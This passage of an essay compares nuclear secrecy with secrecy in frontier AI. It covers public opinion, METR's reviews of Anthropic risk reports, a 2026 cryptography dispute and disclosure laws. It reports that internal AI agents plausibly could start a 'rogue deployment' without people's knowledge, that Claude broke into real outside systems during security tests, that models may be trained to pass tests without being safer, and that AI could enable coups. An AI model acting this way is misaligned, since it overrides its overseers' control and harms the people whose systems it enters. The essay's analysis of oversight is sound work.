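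The choice of facts also matters. In March 2026 Verasight told Americans that China was rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal and then asked about expanding their own. *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 40 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. A few months earlier YouGov (2025) had found 49 per cent in favour of cutting the American arsenal and 25 per cent against. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but a government that chooses which facts to release probably has some influence over public opinion.

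All of these studies recorded what people thought within minutes of reading something. They are good evidence that information can shift attitudes in the short term, but they don't show whether the shift would last through months of argument or change policy. Some evidence suggests that leaders would take notice. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. But that was also a survey about an imaginary case, and the result illustrates that public influence does not always favour restraint.

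### Hazel O'Leary's disclosures

The best real test of public reaction to disclosure came after the Cold War. On 7 December 1993, President Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, announced at a press conference the first of several large releases of nuclear information. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, lists what she had made public by 1997, including a complete list of nuclear tests and their yields, the government's inventories of highly enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium, and most of the secret research on producing fusion with lasers and similar devices. A newspaper columnist called the first release the most devastating attack on American national security since Pearl Harbor.

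O'Leary also opened records of experiments in which government scientists had exposed people to radiation, including the plutonium injections of the 1940s. In response, Clinton appointed an investigative committee in January 1994 and apologised the following year, and the government later compensated some of the families.

The figures on tests and bomb material had much less effect on policy. Aftergood agrees with Wellerstein that the initiative had limited lasting impact. Nobody could take back what O'Leary had published, but her successors behaved more like her predecessors. Aftergood adds that facts of this kind seem to have "less traction on the political process than ever before". He has no reason to play down the initiative's effects, since he has campaigned against secrecy for decades and considers it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since 1945.

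Part of the explanation may be who wanted the information. Environmentalists, arms controllers, fusion scientists and historians each asked for different records, and Aftergood recalls plenty of material that no one wanted. The total size of the plutonium stockpile is valuable to specialists, but voters can't work out from it what to demand.

Another case he mentions turned out differently. In April 1991 *The New York Times* reported on its front page that the Pentagon was secretly developing a nuclear-powered rocket under the name Timberwind. The government soon declassified the programme and then ended it. Disclosure probably achieves most when it gives people something definite to ask for, such as the cancellation of a single project like Timberwind or compensation for the victims of the radiation experiments.

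### Why so few people look

The European polls and O'Leary's experience both support the view that people avoid nuclear policy even when the facts are open, a rival to the claim that secrecy keeps them out of it. Ingram's later essay, *How would humans react to nuclear catastrophe?* (2024), argues that most people prefer not to think about the worst that could happen. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) examines a related possibility, psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. The YouGov poll is also consistent with avoidance: 65 per cent of Americans were worried about experiencing a nuclear war and 46 per cent thought one likely within ten years, yet 52 per cent had never considered what they would do in an attack.

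In *Nuclear Fears*, Rühle (2022), then a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, argues that the public has not become numb and that critics of nuclear weapons mistake the public's disagreement with them for apathy. In his view, people heard Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, did not panic, and largely accepted that giving in would invite more threats. He thinks anti-nuclear movements are weak because their arguments don't persuade people in a dangerous world, and that a country that let fear of nuclear war decide everything would let more ruthless governments take the initiative.

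The absence of protest does not prove ignorance or denial, but it doesn't prove consent either. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, polls that Pelopidas conducted in the same nine countries in 2019 and 2024 show that Europeans did not become more favourable to nuclear weapons. Most respondents felt powerless over nuclear policy and underestimated how many of their fellow citizens supported disarmament. People who think that few others agree with them and that they have no influence may stay quiet whatever they believe.

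History also gives reason to doubt that secrecy is the main cause of public silence. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, when governments published much less than they did after 1993. Peach notes in *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* that the public was more aware of nuclear issues during the Cold War and influenced arms control. Interest fell as governments opened their records, but this does not show that openness has no effect, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and people had good reason to worry less.

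I think avoidance and lack of influence explain public ignorance of basic nuclear facts better than secrecy does, but secrecy may be one reason people feel they have no influence. When Smeltz and colleagues asked Americans who did not want a bigger role in nuclear policy what was stopping them, 25 per cent said they could not make a difference, 22 per cent said they needed to know more, and 8 per cent said they had no access to decision makers. Someone who cannot find out how the government plans to use its arsenal has little reason to learn how large it is.

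How much the average citizen knows is a poor measure of the harm secrecy does. Most citizens learn about a danger from the few scientists, journalists and legislators who study it, as they did with fallout in the 1950s, and secrecy affects those few most.

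## Secrecy around frontier AI

A handful of companies hold most of the important secrets about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), whereas governments have held nearly all the important nuclear secrets. People who study frontier AI on the public's behalf therefore face mainly corporate secrecy, and officials often know less than the companies do.

Some of the people building frontier AI consider it a threat to human survival. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes researchers and industry leaders who think the risk of humanity losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon.

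### Who holds the secrets

The most sensitive secret is a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Weights are closer to Wellerstein's example of the computer virus than to the bomb, because a thief with enough computing hardware could run a stolen model and train away its safeguards with little of the tacit knowledge that building a bomb requires.

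Companies also hide their training methods and how much computing power they use. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. The owner doesn't have to show that disclosure would harm anyone else, or set a date when the secrecy ends. But a competitor who works out the same method independently may use it, whereas the born secret rule also covers independent discoveries.

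Companies keep many models internal for a while before releasing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, including its most capable, Model 2, which it had not released. An unreleased model can still be dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge.

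Companies share some of what they know with governments. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it is unclear why officials keep it quiet.

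Other government work on AI is classified in the ordinary way. Since 2024, for example, Anthropic and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories have tested whether the company's model, Claude, would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Much of that testing has to stay secret, because judging an answer about bomb design involves Restricted Data.

| What is secret | Who decides | Difference from nuclear secrecy |
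| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and training methods | The company | No official has to find that disclosure would damage national security |
| Models used only inside a company | The company | The government may not know what exists |
| Evaluations shared with officials | The company and the agencies | Officials depend heavily on the company's cooperation |
| Classified government work | The agencies | The usual rules apply, but a company may own the model |

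AI secrets also lose their value faster than nuclear secrets. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites some estimates that Chinese AI models are 90 days behind American ones.

No American law makes discoveries about AI secret from the moment they are made. The presidential order on classification does not normally cover a company's own findings, so the government generally needs a contract, a secrecy order on a patent application, or export rules to restrict them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, just before companies had to comply.

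### Reviewers who see what the public cannot

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that developers did not intend. That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

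Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and deserves credit for doing neither. But another company, or Anthropic in worse circumstances, could have used the veto.

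Five days before METR published this review, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see the evidence and share their reasoning with the public. METR also gained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

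METR soon had to use that right. In November it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. AI that builds better AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

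Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was less informative than its private one. In August it told readers that the speed-up was considerable but less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the speed-up had plausibly exceeded two overall. Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader of the public statement could reasonably have imagined 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

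Preparing for outside review can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The company had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR when they noticed that their original search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some. This led them to a fourth incident. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

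Cotra doubts that such reviews can replace public evidence. An accountant can audit a company's books because accountants agree on what the books should contain, but experts have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Developers may also have trained their models to do well on the available tests without making them safer. Without an agreed standard, a trusted reviewer can only report a personal judgement, and scientists elsewhere cannot help to improve the methods unless they can see the evidence.

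It may be possible to publish more than companies usually do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents that the four companies used internally, yet METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Much of the cryptography that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude to find two improved attacks. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could publish both safely.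 The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was still choosing "post-quantum" codes to resist quantum computers and could discard the weak ones.

Other discoveries were harder to handle because they affected cryptography already in use. VandeHei reports that AI companies had been discussing their unexpectedly fast progress with the NSA and another federal office since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. According to two unnamed sources cited by Geo News, Anthropic had been on hold since October, Google's work nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI also stopped. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied.

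Outsiders could only guess whether frontier AI companies were holding back results too dangerous to publish. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to doubt rumours that they were. Four days later, the government announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography currently in use.

That day, three agencies, including the NSA, wrote that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the notices. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

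On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that the findings did not affect the official post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not name the affected algorithms or mention a pause.

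The case for withholding the attacks is strong. Replacing cryptography takes time, and even these two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Most users don't need the mathematics, because the advice is to adopt the new standards whichever old algorithm is weak. Knowing which one is weak would help an organisation with thousands of systems decide which to replace first, but it would also help an attacker.

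It is much less clear that the companies should have stopped the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing discovery. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography's foundations, argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

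Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. Intelligence officials had also feared that China might steal the findings, and the pause avoided that risk for any results not yet produced. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause. If the estimated 90-day lead over China applied to code-breaking, a 60-day delay would use up two-thirds of it, but the lead in this field could be longer or shorter.

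By 7 December the NSA was considering stricter rules that, according to Geo News, could require American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. The 1980 arrangement had allowed cryptographers to ignore the agency's objections. The new rules might deny some foreign researchers access to their own discoveries, which would come close to a "born secret" rule for mathematics without an act of Congress.

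The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A first look would let the agency warn defenders early, but would also let it use a weakness for spying before anyone repaired it. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway.

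### A closed national project

Some people have wanted the government to go much further. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that American AI labs guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically handing them to China. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would run some form of AI project and the main researchers would work in secure facilities. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work.

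The government has not taken over the leading laboratories, but the arguments for doing so remain serious. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a model and concludes that stopping the most capable states would require help from national security agencies. A single government project could also keep dangerous models away from criminals. If companies are cutting corners to beat one another, merging them would remove that pressure and make it easier to halt work when something went wrong.

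The critics' replies mostly concern what other countries would do and who would control the result. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would notice a crash programme, since huge data centres are hard to hide, and might sabotage it before it succeeded. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for a race undermines itself, because if superintelligent AI would give its owner decisive military power, as supporters of a race assume, then a rival has a strong reason to attack first.

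Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar were more worried about the project's own leaders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) they argued that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who have often been able to stop a seizure of power by refusing to take part. Secrecy increases the risk because outsiders could not tell whether someone had trained the AI to be loyal to one person.

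Governments could improve the security of model weights without creating a single project. They could set security standards for several companies and help them defend against foreign spies, while outside scientists kept the ability to examine the models. The companies would still compete, so this addresses the concern about theft better than the concern that competition leads them to cut corners. A closed project would also put its scientists in the same position as those in the hydrogen bomb decision, who could warn only officials responsible for national defence.

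The choice in 2026 is less stark than the 2024 proposals suggested. Companies still own the models, but the NSA vets some of them in secret and has persuaded laboratories to stop a line of research. Soghoian already calls this "nationalising" the work on encryption. Anthropic mentions an agreement with the White House in which the companies also pledged to work with independent evaluators. Both arrangements depend largely on private agreements, and voters have no say in either.

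### What the law makes companies publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to disclose information since August 2025, and it sets stricter duties for developers of the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

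| Law | What the public gets | What officials get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model with a summary of catastrophic risk assessments, and anonymised yearly summaries of incidents from 2027 | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| European Union | A summary of training content and, under the code, a summary of the safety report where it is needed to assess or reduce risk | Technical documents on request, fuller safety reports, and serious incidents |

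Each law gives officials more information than it gives the public. California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's incident reports are exempt from its public records law. The public also receives little information about models that companies use only internally, and European duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. The European Act does not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes.

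Congress has not passed a comparable law. In early December 2026, the newsletter *Transformer* compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harmed other people without being instructed to. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

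These powers would reduce the companies' advantage over the government, but they would not necessarily inform anyone else. A regulator could block a model and classify its reasons, or approve one and leave the public to take the decision on trust. Liability might reveal more, because plaintiffs can often obtain a company's internal documents, though only after someone has been harmed.

Citizens of other countries would get even less from an American regulator. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and report every year. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can help countries without their own AI companies interpret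 public information. But it covers only non-military uses of AI and, like the UN's experts on nuclear war, cannot make anyone hand over evidence, so it will see the most important evidence about unreleased models only if the companies or their governments choose to share it.

### What to hide and what to publish

| Information | Why the public needs it | Danger in publishing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
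| Weights of the most capable models | Outside scientists can test a model fully | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Working attack methods | Very few people need them | Attackers can use them before defenders are ready |
| What models can do | Voters and other governments can prepare | A rival or criminal learns what is possible |
| Incidents | People can judge whether safeguards work | A report may reveal a weakness that nobody has repaired |
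| Estimates of risk and of the pace of research | People can decide whether development should slow | The supporting evidence may help competitors |

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights and attack methods, which are data hazards in Bostrom's terms. Companies should normally publish other information, but even disclosing that a capability exists can encourage others to look for it, just as the bombing of Hiroshima showed other countries that an atomic bomb was possible. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore could not warn the public about the cryptographic weaknesses without also telling foreign code-breakers that there was something to find.

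Delaying publication resolves many of the conflicts over disclosing incidents. A full account does little damage once the company has repaired the weakness, so a law could require publication by a fixed date. Trade secrets have no comparable point after which they are safe to publish. Delay also works badly for estimates of risk, because people need them while they can still influence the decision. A company can often publish an estimate and its uncertainty without the method behind it. A competitor would learn very little about how to train a model from the figure 1.97, but a legislator would learn a good deal about how much time is left to write a law.

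The conflict between secrecy and public deliberation is hardest to resolve when nobody can defend against a capability. Users could respond to the warning about cryptography by switching to existing standards. If a company found that its model could help someone design a new pathogen, the public would have no comparable defense, and an announcement might attract the people most likely to misuse the model. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in September 2026, when it judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company announced the finding and planned to limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers at first. The public therefore had a reason to ask whether anyone should build such a model before its strongest capabilities were widely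 available.
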